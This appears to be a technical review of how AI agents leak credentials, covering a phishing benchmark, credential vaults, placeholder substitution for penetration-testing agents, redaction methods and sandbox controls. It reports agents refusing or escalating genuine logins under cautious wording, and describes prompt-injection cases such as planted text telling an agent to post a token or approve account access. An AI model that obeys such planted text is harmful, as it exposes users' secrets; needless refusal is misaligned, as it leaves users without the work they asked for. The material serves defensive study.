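*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents give credentials to the wrong recipient. It uses 15 invented services, including banks and health providers, which run in a local simulator with fake account data. Some of the login pages are phishing pages, which imitate a service to collect passwords. In the two main sets of tasks, each phishing case has a matching case with the genuine page.

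In the 512 directed tasks, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in. In the 256 inbox tasks, the agent sorts email unattended. The user doesn't ask it to sign in, but one of the messages, genuine or fake, prompts it to.

Each phishing page has one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numeric address or a certificate warning. The researchers counted a leak whenever the simulator's records showed that the agent had submitted any account information to an unauthorised page. They counted a genuine case as a false refusal if the agent submitted no form, although some agents had only ignored the message or referred it to the user.

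| Model | Directed: leaked to a false page | Directed: genuine login not attempted | Inbox: leaked to a false page | Inbox: genuine login not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
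| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

All seven models leaked in both settings. They leaked less in the inbox tasks, but they also attempted far fewer genuine logins there.

The researchers combine the two measures in a score called balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false pages from which the agent withheld information and the share of genuine pages where it submitted a form. An agent that never logged in anywhere would score 50%, because it would get 100% on the false pages and 0% on the genuine ones. Opus 4.8 scored 54.9% in the inbox tasks, so its leak rate of 1.8% mostly reflects how seldom it logged in and is weak evidence that it could recognise a false page. In the directed tasks it leaked far more often but scored 81.1%.

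### What caution costs

The researchers varied the wording of the tasks. In directed tasks with cautious wording, the user expressed doubt about the address and asked the agent to check it first. This cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 59.9% with neutral wording to 9.4%, but the share of genuine logins the model did not attempt rose from zero to 46.9%. In the inbox tasks, cautious wording kept the leak rates of the five commercial models at or below 3.1%, but none attempted more than 4.2% of the genuine logins.

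This is likely because a warning gives the agent no new information about which page is genuine. If the agent is no better at telling the pages apart, it can reduce leaks only by logging in less often.

A strict rule can have the same effect even when the agent has the information it needs. In some inbox tasks, the researchers listed each service's official domain and told the agent to enter account data nowhere else. Gemini's leaks fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but the share of genuine logins it attempted also fell, from 68.8% to 12.5%. GPT-5.6-luna improved on both measures under the same rule, so a team can't assume that a policy tested on one model will suit another.

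### Checking the destination

Some directed tasks gave the agent the official domains and told it to compare the page's domain with them before entering a password. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of genuine logins it failed to attempt fell from 25% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. General advice to act safely only reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate to 70.3%.

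The comparison works better than a warning because it gives the agent a reason to go ahead on a genuine page as well as to stop on a false one. But the researchers added the list of domains and the instruction together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

With this check, Opus 4.8 still leaked in 12.0% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 12.5%. One of the eight warning signs, an unencrypted connection to the correct domain, accounts for 12.5% of the false cases. Across all the directed tasks, Opus leaked on 90.6% of pages with this sign and Sonnet on 87.5%. Both models therefore probably followed the rule almost perfectly and leaked mainly over unencrypted connections, because the rule mentioned the domain but not encryption. A password sent over such a connection reaches the right company, but anyone who can watch the network traffic can also read it.

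A tool that compared addresses for the agent gave similar results. But the agent could still submit a password without using the tool, whereas software between the agent and the network can apply the check to every request.

### Refusing a false page without finishing the task

In a third set of tasks, the false email was about a real problem, such as an unpaid bill. The agent could find the genuine site's address in the account data or work it out from an earlier email. To succeed, it had to send the right password to the genuine site and nothing to the false one.

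The models rarely succeeded. GPT-5-mini succeeded most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases, but it leaked credentials in another 10.4% and neither succeeded nor leaked any in the remaining 61.9%. Opus didn't leak credentials in any case, but it didn't succeed in any either.

Finding the sign-in address was part of the difficulty. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases when the account data contained the full address, compared with 17.3% when it had to take the domain from an old email. Another difficulty seems to have been that it was unclear whether the model was allowed to act. It succeeded in 54.2% of cases when the wording stressed urgency and in none when the wording was cautious.

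Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious request can require the agent to get confirmation before it enters anything sensitive, so stopping may be the right response. Opus escalated the problem in 722 of the 768 cases in the wider set. Many people would want an agent that holds their bank password to do this, but during an overnight security test, there might be nobody to read the question until morning.

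### An inbox and a security assessment

An agent that assesses software is in a similar position in some respects. It works unattended for hours while holding credentials, reads text that strangers may have written, and has to decide where it may send a password. The leaks in the inbox tasks are relevant because nobody had asked those agents to log in.

But several of the warning signs in CredLeakBench are normal in an assessment. Internal test systems often have numeric addresses, unencrypted connections or certificates that cause warnings. An agent that avoided all of these could not test many of the systems it was meant to test. A penetration test normally starts with a list of the systems in scope, and that list is a better guide than the look of an address.

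The benchmark also covers only secrets with a known owner and an official domain. A password an agent finds in a configuration file may have neither, so the agent would have nothing to compare the destination with.

The leak rates also don't count disclosure to the model's provider. The researchers call the account data a "vault", but in the inbox tasks the agent receives it as text, with only instructions to protect it. If a company used real passwords with a hosted model in this way, the provider would receive them in every run, including runs the benchmark counts as safe.

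### A request to GitHub without the token

An actual vault keeps supplied secrets from the provider's model as well. Kenney and colleagues describe how their company's product, Corvic Security Vault, does this. Each outside service has a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, the credential and the credential's place in a request. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

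Suppose an agent has to read a client's private bug reports on GitHub.

1. The client creates a token that can only read those reports, and stores it in the vault with the address api.github.com.
2. The harness tells the model that a GitHub connector is available. Only the connector's identifier enters the context.
3. The model writes a request for the reports, and the harness runs it in a sandbox. The request contains no token.
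4. Trusted software outside the sandbox compares the request's destination with the address in the connector. They match, so the software adds the token and sends the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub returns the reports, and the harness adds them to the context.

The model has now read the reports without receiving the token, so if planted text in a report tells the agent to reveal the token, the agent has nothing to reveal. Withholding the token removes introduction and propagation, the first two stages of Kenney and colleagues' chain.

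OpenAI and Anthropic offer a variant in which the sandbox stores a placeholder in an environment variable. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy (a program that passes on network traffic) replaces it with the real key. A command that prints the variable, like the one NordLayer's assistant ran, would print only the placeholder.

OpenAI's proxy supplies keys only over encrypted connections, which prevents the failure seen with Opus and Sonnet. The proxy can't log in to most databases, because they don't use web requests. It also can't handle keys that sign requests, such as AWS keys, because the signing happens inside the sandbox, where the key isn't available. In these cases, OpenAI advises customers to keep the credential in their own application and let the agent call the operation as a tool.

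A customer who uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's vault has given the key to that company. This is an improvement, because the key is kept in a store built for secrets and stays out of conversations and logs, but a client who has not authorised the company to hold its credentials would still have reason to object. OpenAI's placeholders also work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. An assessor who has to keep a key inside the client's network therefore needs a vault there.

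### Sixteen probes and one failed call

Kenney and colleagues tested their vault on 27 September 2026 with two sets of scripted probes, one using a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. All 16 security probes gave the expected result.

In the GitHub test, a request for the user's profile succeeded although the code that sent it had no token. The researchers also found no credentials that an agent's code could reach. The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained none, and the 12 usual credential files they checked for did not exist. Keys easily end up in such places by accident. The harness in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment on whether coding agents respect boundaries set in a rules file, left four vendors' API keys in every agent's environment.

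The researchers also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the responses contained a token. They then sent a request to OpenAI's API while the GitHub connector was attached, and the response indicated that the request had no credentials. The successful GitHub call makes these results more convincing, because a vault that never supplied a token would also have passed the other tests.

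A call to FRED failed because the connector put the key in a header (a labelled field sent with the request), while FRED requires it as part of the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so the failed call counted as neither a security pass nor a security failure. The call exposed no credential, but this kind of setup error could lead to a leak later, because an agent whose approved route fails may look for another one, as the agents in both NordLayer incidents did.

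Sixteen chosen probes cannot give a failure rate, and Kenney and colleagues do not claim one. They recognised credentials by known formats and variable names, so they could have missed a key in an unusual format. Fake keys with a unique marker, like those in the SkillsMP study, would have allowed an exact search. They also didn't test redirects, in which an approved site forwards a request to a different address. Most importantly, the probes were fixed scripts, not a hijacked model spending hours looking for a way around the vault. Nobody outside the company repeated the tests.

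### Misusing a key without seeing it

An attacker who controls the agent may not need to see the token. If the client in the GitHub example had stored a token that also allowed writing, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to copy the private bug reports into a public repository. The request would go to the approved address, so the vault would add the token, and the reports would become public even though the token stayed secret.

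Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with several agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service that processes the payment can check the credential, but not whether the user wanted a payment.

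*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines a case in which checking the address would not help either. Text on a web page leads a browser agent to approve another application's request for access to the user's account. The agent presses the real button on the service's real page. The application keeps its access even if the session is closed or the vault is emptied.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, before and after adding a vault, by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault does not change what the token allows. They were judging their own product, but the small second reduction is believable, and reporting it goes against their commercial interest.

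### Limits on destination, action and duration

A vault therefore has to hide a key and also restrict what the agent can do with it. The restrictions for the GitHub token might look like this.

| Restriction | Setting for the GitHub token | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | api.github.com only, over an encrypted connection | Sending the token to another server | Everything the token allows on GitHub |
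| Action | Read bug reports in one repository | Posting, deleting, and reading other repositories | Reading reports that the task does not need |
| Duration and volume | Until the test ends, with a cap on requests | Use after the test, and copying in bulk | Misuse during the test, within the cap |

Destination is the easiest of these to set. Anthropic lets a customer limit a key to listed hosts or allow it on any host the agent can reach. With the broader setting, the network's allowlist is the only control on where the key goes. OpenAI keeps the list of hosts that can receive a key separate from the network allowlist, so an assessor can let an agent read a public website without sending the client's token there.

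The issuer can restrict actions through the token's permissions, which is the better place to start because those limits hold even if the vault fails. But some issuers offer only broad permissions, and then the vault has to be stricter. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local program that does this. The agent asks for permission to make one kind of request, such as sending a message to a single address in a set format. If the policy allows it, the program issues a permit that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of uses. It then checks each request before adding the key. For remote logins, it runs the command itself, checks the server's identity, and limits the command, the number of arguments and the output size.

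Because the agent proposes the limits, a hijacked agent could ask for broad ones. How strict the design is therefore depends on the policy that approves the limits.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the key directly. In tests with prompts meant to extract a web API key, both of those systems leaked it every time, while CapSeal never did. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to the median web request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

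Another test measured how often a prompt could make the agent use a key outside its permitted scope. The rate was zero for CapSeal and for the two systems without its protections, so the test gives no evidence that the restrictions prevent misuse. Testing them would require an attack that succeeds when the restrictions are off.

A cap on volume limits the damage when an agent misuses an action it needs. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which a proxy limits the frequency and size of an agent's requests. An attacker could still take some patient records through such a proxy, but copying a whole database would take longer and be easier to notice.

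How long a key remains usable depends on its issuer as well as the vault. OpenAI warns that deleting a key from its vault doesn't revoke the key with its issuer or stop a running session. A replacement key takes effect only in new OpenAI sessions, whereas Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that running sessions pick it up on their next call. If an owner discovers misuse during a test, the safest response is to revoke the key with its issuer first, since that works whatever the vault does.

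Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for some actions, such as deleting or publishing data. This is sensible if the requests are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts became more frequent, so an assessor who must review every request will probably soon approve a bad one.

### Secrets that nobody put in the vault

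A vault works well for a supplied secret like the GitHub token because the client can record the address the token belongs to and test the connector before the assessment begins.

Neither is possible for a discovered secret, such as a database password in a configuration file. A vault can even help deliver that password to the model provider. If the client's token allows the agent to read code, the vault adds the token to a request for the configuration file, and GitHub returns the file with the password inside. The probes of Corvic's vault looked for the connector's own credential, so they would not have tested for this.

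Software could examine each reply before it enters the context and replace any secret with a placeholder, as Belt and Ridge Security do in penetration tests. The software would need to recognise the secret and know which server it opens and what the agent may do there, but the file may contain neither of these details. A vault could block the use of a discovered secret until a person supplied them, but the test would then stop at every new secret.

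An assessor can still tell the agent to report a password's location but not its value. This may keep the password out of the final report, but the provider will already have received it.

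## Penetration tests in which the model sees placeholders

A penetration-testing agent often finds a secret in one step and needs it in a later one. In the earlier example, the agent read the database password at step 3 and tried it at step 12. This reuse makes it harder to hide the password from the model provider, because the model has to plan a login with a password it has never received.

A secret discovered during the test can't be put in a vault beforehand, so the harness has to register it after the tool returns its output and before the next request goes to the model provider.

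### A token that turns up in a reply

In Ridge Security's example, an application's reply gives the agent another user's email address and access token. To find out whether the token also opens the administrators' part of the application, the agent has to use it. Ridge Security's and Belt's designs handle this in roughly the same way.

1. The harness scans the reply on the tester's side, before the model sees any of it.
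2. It stores the real token and writes ACCESS_TOKEN_03 in its place. The email address becomes EMAIL_02.
3. The model reads that the reply contained an access token. It proposes a request to the administrators' address, with ACCESS_TOKEN_03 as the credential.
4. The harness checks whether this agent and this tool may use the token for this purpose.
5. If they may, the harness inserts the real token and sends the request.
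6. It scans the new reply before passing it on, because the reply may repeat the token or contain other secrets.

The scan has to run locally. Ridge Security points out that asking a remote model whether a text contains a password already discloses the text, however good the model might be at spotting passwords.

Plain redaction would protect the token equally well at step 2 but would stop the test at step 3. If the harness wrote only "[REDACTED]", the output would show that something was missing but give the model no way to request it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building coding agents, uses one fixed label for every secret in tool output. This works because those secrets are supplied under names that the agent can write in a command to have the values filled in. A discovered token has no name, so the harness must assign one before the model can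 refer to it.

The placeholder for a credential also has to stay the same throughout the test. If one password opens both a test account and an administrator's account, the model sees the same placeholder twice and can report the reuse as a flaw. In the database example, the provider would have received 93 copies of a placeholder instead of 93 copies of the password.

### Where the real value may go

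The permission check at step 4 matters because a model can send a secret it has never seen. If a web page contains a planted instruction to post ACCESS_TOKEN_03 to a stranger's server, and the model follows it, a harness that fills in every placeholder would deliver the real token. Belt warns that planted instructions can trick a model that holds a secret into sending it. Placeholders stop the model from revealing the secret directly, but the function that restores values in Belt's published code replaces every placeholder in a command without checking the destination. A tester who reused the code would need to add that check.

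A penetration test already has a list of systems in scope, so the harness could refuse to send a discovered secret to any system not on the list. That rule would allow the request in Ridge Security's example and block requests to the stranger's server. A stricter rule, under which a secret may only go back to the system where the agent found it, would have prevented the database test, because the password was in a file on one machine and gave access to another.

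Xia and Park's SlotGuard, the filter that replaces secrets with realistic placeholders, restores a secret only if it issued the placeholder itself. It treats invented placeholders as ordinary text. In their tests, it rejected all 64 improper requests they constructed, some of which used forged placeholders.

Ridge Security adds that a secret hidden from the model can still appear in debug logs, caches, error reports and saved files. Its post describes a design and gives no measurements. According to the company, existing benchmarks test parts of the process, such as detecting credentials, but none tests all of it.

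### Belt's experiments on practice machines

Belt's June 2026 article reports tests of the loop on machines from Hack The Box, a company that provides deliberately vulnerable computers for practice.

For the first test, he put together sample tool output from a machine's public walkthrough. The output contained two password hashes and a password that a cracking program had recovered from one of them. His first detector matched known formats and found both hashes, but it missed the password, a seven-character word with one letter swapped for a digit. A randomness score would also have missed it at the 3.5 threshold in MongoDB's sample rule, because seven characters can score at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8.

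Belt then changed the detector to recognize the cracking program's output format, which puts the hash first, then a colon and the password. The second version found all three. Once the software has stored a value, it replaces every later exact copy, regardless of the surrounding text. Adding a randomness check found nothing more and produced one false alarm. Belt knew all three answers when he wrote the second version, so the perfect score shows only that the fix worked on the case that prompted it.

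Belt then gave the cleaned output to a model and asked which credential gave administrator access and how to use it. The model chose the right one and copied its placeholder exactly into a command. He does not report running that command.

In the last and longest test, a model proposed one command per turn for six turns, and the software ran each one on a practice Windows server. This time the software replaced the names of machines, domains and users as well as secrets. The model's task was only to list what was on the network, not to break in. It came across new machines and accounts, received placeholders for them and continued to reason about them correctly. Belt then searched everything the model had seen for the values he had supplied, for anything in the format of an address, name or secret, and for every value the software had stored. All three searches found nothing.

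All three audits would have missed a password that the detector had not recognised and that had no typical format. As far as the article shows, the agent reused names it had discovered, but not secrets. Belt lists a full attack with discovered hashes and login tickets as future work. The only evidence that the agent can find a secret and use it later is therefore one correct command that nobody ran.

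One author ran the experiments on practice machines with one provider's model. They show that the loop can work, but they are too few to give a failure rate. Other testers are building similar tools, such as *PromptZero*, a local proxy that replaces secrets and client data in prompts and restores them in the responses.

### Eight ways to keep a prompt private

In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) compared placeholders with seven other methods. They wrote 1,300 artificial prompts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive items in them. The most relevant group has 300 prompts, mostly configuration files and code, with 730 marked items such as API keys and passwords. The researchers tested rephrasing and noise on top of placeholders.

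| Method | What it does with a prompt | Secrets that left whole | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local answering | A small local model answers simple prompts, and the rest go out unchanged | 24.2% | About 2.6 seconds per prompt, and weaker answers |
| Placeholders | Replaces whatever the detector finds | 16.2% | About 0.02 seconds |
| Rephrasing | A local model also rewrites the text | 21.4% | About 2.5 seconds |
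| Noise | Also swaps a few words for similar ones | 24.4% | About 0.02 seconds |
| Protected hardware | Sends readable text to a model in a sealed part of a server | No comparable figure | Needs special servers |
| Split model | Runs the model's first layers locally and sends on the intermediate numbers | Simulated only | Others can sometimes reconstruct the text |
| Encrypted computing | The model works on text that stays encrypted | Simulated only | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower |
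| Shared computing | Several servers each receive a meaningless part | Simulated only | 100 to 1,000 times slower, and the servers must not cooperate |

For protected hardware, the researchers built only the software that checks the server's identity and did not run a model behind it.

The differences among the three rows with placeholders probably mean little. Rephrasing and noise come after the replacement, so they should not bring back a secret the software has already removed, yet the two rows that add them are worse than placeholders alone. In their recommendations, Agyemang and colleagues also give 24.4% for placeholders alone, which suggests that the figures come from different runs or versions of the detector. Between a sixth and a quarter of the secrets got through whole. Counting fragments of four or more characters as well raises the share for placeholders to 31.8%.

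Combining local answering with placeholders cut the share of whole secrets to 4.2%, and adding rephrasing cut it to 3.6%. Most of this improvement came from sending fewer prompts. The local model handled 224 of the 300 prompts, so only about a quarter went out, and a quarter of the 16.2% rate for placeholders alone is about 4%. Template prompts may be simple enough for a small model, but many steps in a penetration test are too complex for one. A test that sent every step to the outside model would return to the 16.2% rate.

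The comparison also measured how placeholders affect the answers. A small local model answered 50 of the prompts with and without them, then judged the answer to the original prompt better 80% of the time. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary, and a stronger model might handle missing details better. In *Say Something Else* (2026), a study of general privacy tasks with seven leading models, pseudonyms kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected text, compared with 86.6% when the information was left out.

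### What a placeholder should look like

Belt's placeholders use capital letters and underscores, like the names of environment variables. He expected models to copy them exactly because they look like code, and the model did so in every run.

Bracketed placeholders worked badly for Attic Security, which uses Claude to investigate alerts on clients' networks. According to its *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data*, the firm first replaced email addresses with tags such as "[User_Email_1]". These tags look wrong in a database query, so when Claude had to write queries containing them, it invented a realistic user name and searched for that instead.

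The firm then tried realistic fake email addresses. Claude shortened them to the part before the @ sign. The software did not recognise the short form, so it did not translate it back, and the queries found nothing. The software now stores both forms. It also holds back the last 80 characters of each piece of a streamed reply until the next piece arrives, because a fake name can be split between two pieces.

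Xia and Park measured how much the format matters. They gave four models 200 tasks like those in a software project, first with the original text and then with three kinds of replacement.

| What the model saw | Tasks completed, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% to 100% |
| One generic label | 2.5% |
| Placeholders naming the type of value | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 89.5% to 100% |

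The low scores for placeholders seem to conflict with Belt's results, but the tests differ, so the scores do not show that hiding only passwords would ruin a penetration test. Xia and Park's software also replaced file paths, and a model that cannot see a file's folder or type will struggle to choose the right file. SlotGuard keeps the end of the path visible. The placeholders in Xia and Park's comparison also contained random characters, which are probably harder to copy than a number.

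If a penetration test uses realistic fake secrets and the model changes one character of a fake password, the harness no longer recognises it and sends it to the target without substituting the real one. The login fails, and the agent may report that the password it found does not work. A garbled placeholder would also make the login fail, but a person reading the log could see why.

### Secrets that get past the filter

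Ordinary-looking passwords are hard for every detector described here to find. The simplest detector that Agyemang and colleagues tested, which used only patterns, missed all the passwords. Belt's approach of learning each tool's output layout works better, but somebody has to write the rules for every tool, and a developer's own script has no standard layout.

Late detection also exposes credentials. Suppose the harness misses the database password in the configuration file at step 3 and detects it only when the model writes it into a command at step 12. The harness can hide every later copy, but the password has already gone to the provider in requests 4 to 12.

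Replacing every exact copy of a password can also go wrong if the password is a common word. One of the practice machines that researchers at TU Wien use has an administrator account called root, whose password is also "root". Software that replaced the word everywhere would put a password placeholder where file listings normally show the account name. A model that knows what such listings look like could then work out the password.

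Belt warns that if an agent encodes a file of secrets or cuts pieces from it, an exact search for the stored values will miss the results. The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent relied on the same weakness, but here an honest agent could cause the leak by accident, through its choice of command. In Xia and Park's test, placeholders alone let through 200 of 852 planted credentials (23.5%). These were the 200 that the researchers had deliberately split. The full version of SlotGuard links the pieces of a split value and stopped all 200, though it may miss a kind of alteration that its makers did not anticipate. A tester can reduce the problem by having the harness decode text before scanning it and block commands that encode files known to contain secrets.

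A tool has to read the text in a screenshot before it can look for sensitive items there. In *AnonLFI 2.0*, Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that prepares security incident data for sharing. The tool found 13 of the 21 sensitive items in an attack report that included a picture of a terminal window. Five of the eight misses occurred because it misread a machine's name, which was in dark blue on purple. It found 41 of 48 items in a scanner's text report, but the seven it missed included a credential in an unusual format.

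If a harness sends screenshots to a model, replacing sensitive words in the text it extracts from them leaves those words visible in the images. The harness has to cover them in the images or send only the cleaned text. Sending only text is safer if the test doesn't depend on how a page looks.

### Evidence that the filter removes

Belt errs on the side of hiding too much, because a false alarm removes only some context, while a leaked secret can't be taken back. But in the first session Attic Security measured, 65 of 79 replacements (82%) were false alarms. Most were names of permissions in Microsoft's systems, which contain dots and therefore look like web addresses, so Claude could no longer tell which permission an application had requested. The firm says it reduced the rate to almost zero with a list of more than 8,000 technical terms and rules for recognising code.

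Correct replacements can hide evidence as well. An attacker may register a domain that differs from Microsoft's by one letter. A model would notice this at once if it saw the domain, but it cannot tell a genuine domain from a false one when both are replaced with neutral placeholders. A login from the Netherlands followed soon afterwards by one from Russia is also suspicious, but the model cannot see this if meaningless numbers replace both IP addresses. Attic Security now replaces an address with another from the same network, so the country and hosting company stay visible. It also labels domains as internal, partner or external.

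A penetration tester can avoid much of this by treating secrets separately from other details. The model rarely needs a password itself, though it may need a note that the password is short or easy to guess, which the harness can add to the placeholder. A server's name or software version can be the finding itself, and there is no reason to hide such details if the client's agreement with the provider allows sending them.

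*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) reports that pseudonyms hardly changed how models rated the severity of security records. This is weak support for hiding everything, because the models could barely do the task even without pseudonyms. One model scored 0.136 with the original records and 0.146 with pseudonyms, where 1 is a perfect score.

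### What stable placeholders reveal

Each placeholder stays the same throughout the test, so the provider can, as Belt notes, count the machines, see which ones communicate and recognise the same account in different steps. The text around a placeholder may also reveal what it replaces. In his six-step run, the guest account became EXEGOL_USER_3, but the text beside it still described the account as built in for guest access.

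Without names, such a map is of limited use to someone who steals the provider's logs. It becomes more useful if they can identify the client, perhaps from an unusual product or the wording of an error message. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link pseudonymous online accounts to each other and to real people, using details in what people post. A network is different from a person's posts, but details accumulate around a fixed placeholder as they do around a pseudonym.

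Using new placeholders for every test makes it harder to connect two tests of the same client. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) has the same aim for personal data, and assumes that the provider keeps its logs and compares sessions. Belt also considers changing the placeholders at every turn for extremely sensitive work. That would hide the structure, but the model would have trouble recognising that a password from step 3 is the one it needs at step 12.

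### A model on the tester's own machine

If the model runs inside the assessment environment, no model provider receives the context, so a missed password or an unreadable screenshot matters much less. Attic Security says that a local model is safer if it can do the work, although no open model it tried came close to Claude Opus at investigating alerts. *WiFiPenTester* (2026) describes a wireless network testing tool that withholds recorded traffic, cryptographic material and client identifiers from the model, and can also use a local model.

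In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) of TU Wien tested two small local models on one part of a penetration test, gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine from an ordinary account. Both models fit on a single consumer graphics card. At first, each solved one of the 12 practice machines (8%). With a hint for each machine and five improvements to the harness, such as a checklist and a step for reflecting on each result, both solved 67%.

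GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, also solved 67% of the machines with hints but no other help. A machine counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Without hints, the improvements helped the small models only a little.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained an even smaller model specifically for this task. It succeeded within 20 rounds in 93.3% of its runs on 12 practice machines, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 4.7, and each success cost about 83 times less to run. The model had 10 runs on each machine, and its only failures were eight of the 10 runs on the one machine whose type of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. A local model trained like this may therefore suit routine checks, while an unfamiliar weakness still needs a stronger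 model or a person. Larger open models are more capable, but Probst and colleagues note that the strongest need data-centre hardware, which few testers can bring to a client.

A tester also has to check whether the software around a local model uses outside services. Probst and colleagues' harness uses a model run by OpenAI to index reference documents, then looks up those that match each command's output. Such a lookup normally sends the search text to the same model, so parts of the output, including any password in it, could go to OpenAI even when the main model runs locally. That did no harm on practice machines, but a tester working for a client would need to replace the indexing model with a local one.

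Even when no outside service is used, the tester's own machine keeps copies of what the model was sent. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) studied popular programs for running models locally. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered, and found that some applications also save conversations unencrypted. In llama.cpp, a widely used program, one user could restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. If a testing firm ran one such server for several clients, a person working for one client could read passwords found at another.

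On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues also counted 32,723 servers running Ollama, another such program, that anyone on the internet could reach. A firm that uses a local model to protect its clients' secrets should run a separate server for each client, block connections from outside the assessment environment and delete the saved conversations after the test.

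## Limits on which files an agent reads and which addresses it reaches

Few testers can do all their work with a local model, so most agents send their context to an outside company. An owner can keep a secret out of that context by stopping the agent from opening the file that holds it. Network limits let the agent read the secret but restrict where its commands can send it. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both, because a hijacked agent with an open network could send out login keys, and one with free access to files could change the system to gain network access.

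### Ignore files

Defra, the UK government's environment department, warns its developers that AI coding assistants can read .env files, where many projects keep passwords. Defra's *Security* recommends an ignore file that lists what the assistant should skip, and gives .github/copilot-ignore as the file for GitHub Copilot.

GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* describes a different control, in which an administrator lists the paths to exclude in the settings of the repository, organisation or enterprise. The instructions don't mention the file that Defra names, so a team that adds it has no documented reason to expect it to work with Copilot, and might not notice a problem until a password leaked.

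Content exclusion requires a Business or Enterprise plan, and GitHub says it does not cover symbolic links (files that point to other files). For a long time it also did not apply to Copilot's command-line tool or to agent mode in code editors, where Copilot acts most independently. GitHub announced on 2 September 2026 that the Copilot app and command-line tool now apply exclusions (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*). The announcement does not mention agent mode in editors, so a team that uses it should test whether exclusions work there before relying on them.

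Copilot enforces its own file exclusions. The operating system would still let it open an excluded file, so a bug or an unsupported mode is enough to expose the file.

### Deny rules and the command sandbox

Deny rules are also settings inside Claude Code. For example, a user can forbid it to read the .env file in the current folder, and the harness checks the rule before it runs a tool. This is stronger than a line in CLAUDE.md because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

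Permission rules don't constrain what a command does once the agent has started it, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. Suppose a deny rule covers the configuration file with the database password, and the agent runs the project's tests. The test program opens the file itself, as it does for every developer. If the login fails and the program prints the connection details, the harness adds the password to the context.

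Claude Code's sandbox blocks this route because the operating system enforces it on shell commands and every process they start. With the file on the sandbox's deny list, the test program could not open it. But the sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files, or MCP servers, so the University of Vermont (2026) tells its staff that permission rules and the sandbox cover different tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so a deny rule for reading can cover both the file tool and shell commands. The file tool can still read a path that is denied only in the sandbox settings.

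Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, its default settings still let commands read almost the whole computer, including credential files, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. If a required component is missing, or the machine runs Windows without its Linux subsystem, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to exit instead.

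A user can also have the sandbox show commands a placeholder and add the real credential to outgoing requests, as a vault does. For a credential in a file, the user can write a pattern that matches the secret part. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, the sandbox by default skips the masking and leaves the real file readable. Anthropic recommends denying access to the file if the pattern might miss the secret.

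Codex also treats files and environment variables differently. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* that Codex's filter keeps environment variables from the commands Codex runs, but does not stop Codex from reading a .env file as text.

The harness may also load a secret before any rule applies. In *From .env to Leakage*, Goldberg describes a developer whose Claude Code used a network proxy configured only in a project's .env file. It stopped using the proxy when the developer moved the file out of the project. Goldberg works for Knostic, which sells a product to prevent such leaks, and he only guesses at the cause. The case shows that the program used a value from the file, but not that it sent the value to the model. Still, moving the file is a better remedy than a rule about which tools may open it.

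### A separate account or machine

If the agent runs under a separate user account, the operating system limits the harness and its add-ons as well as the commands the agent runs. The tester creates an account for the agent, gives it a copy of the project, and keeps personal keys readable only by the tester's own account. The agent's account must not have administrator rights, because they would let the agent read everything.

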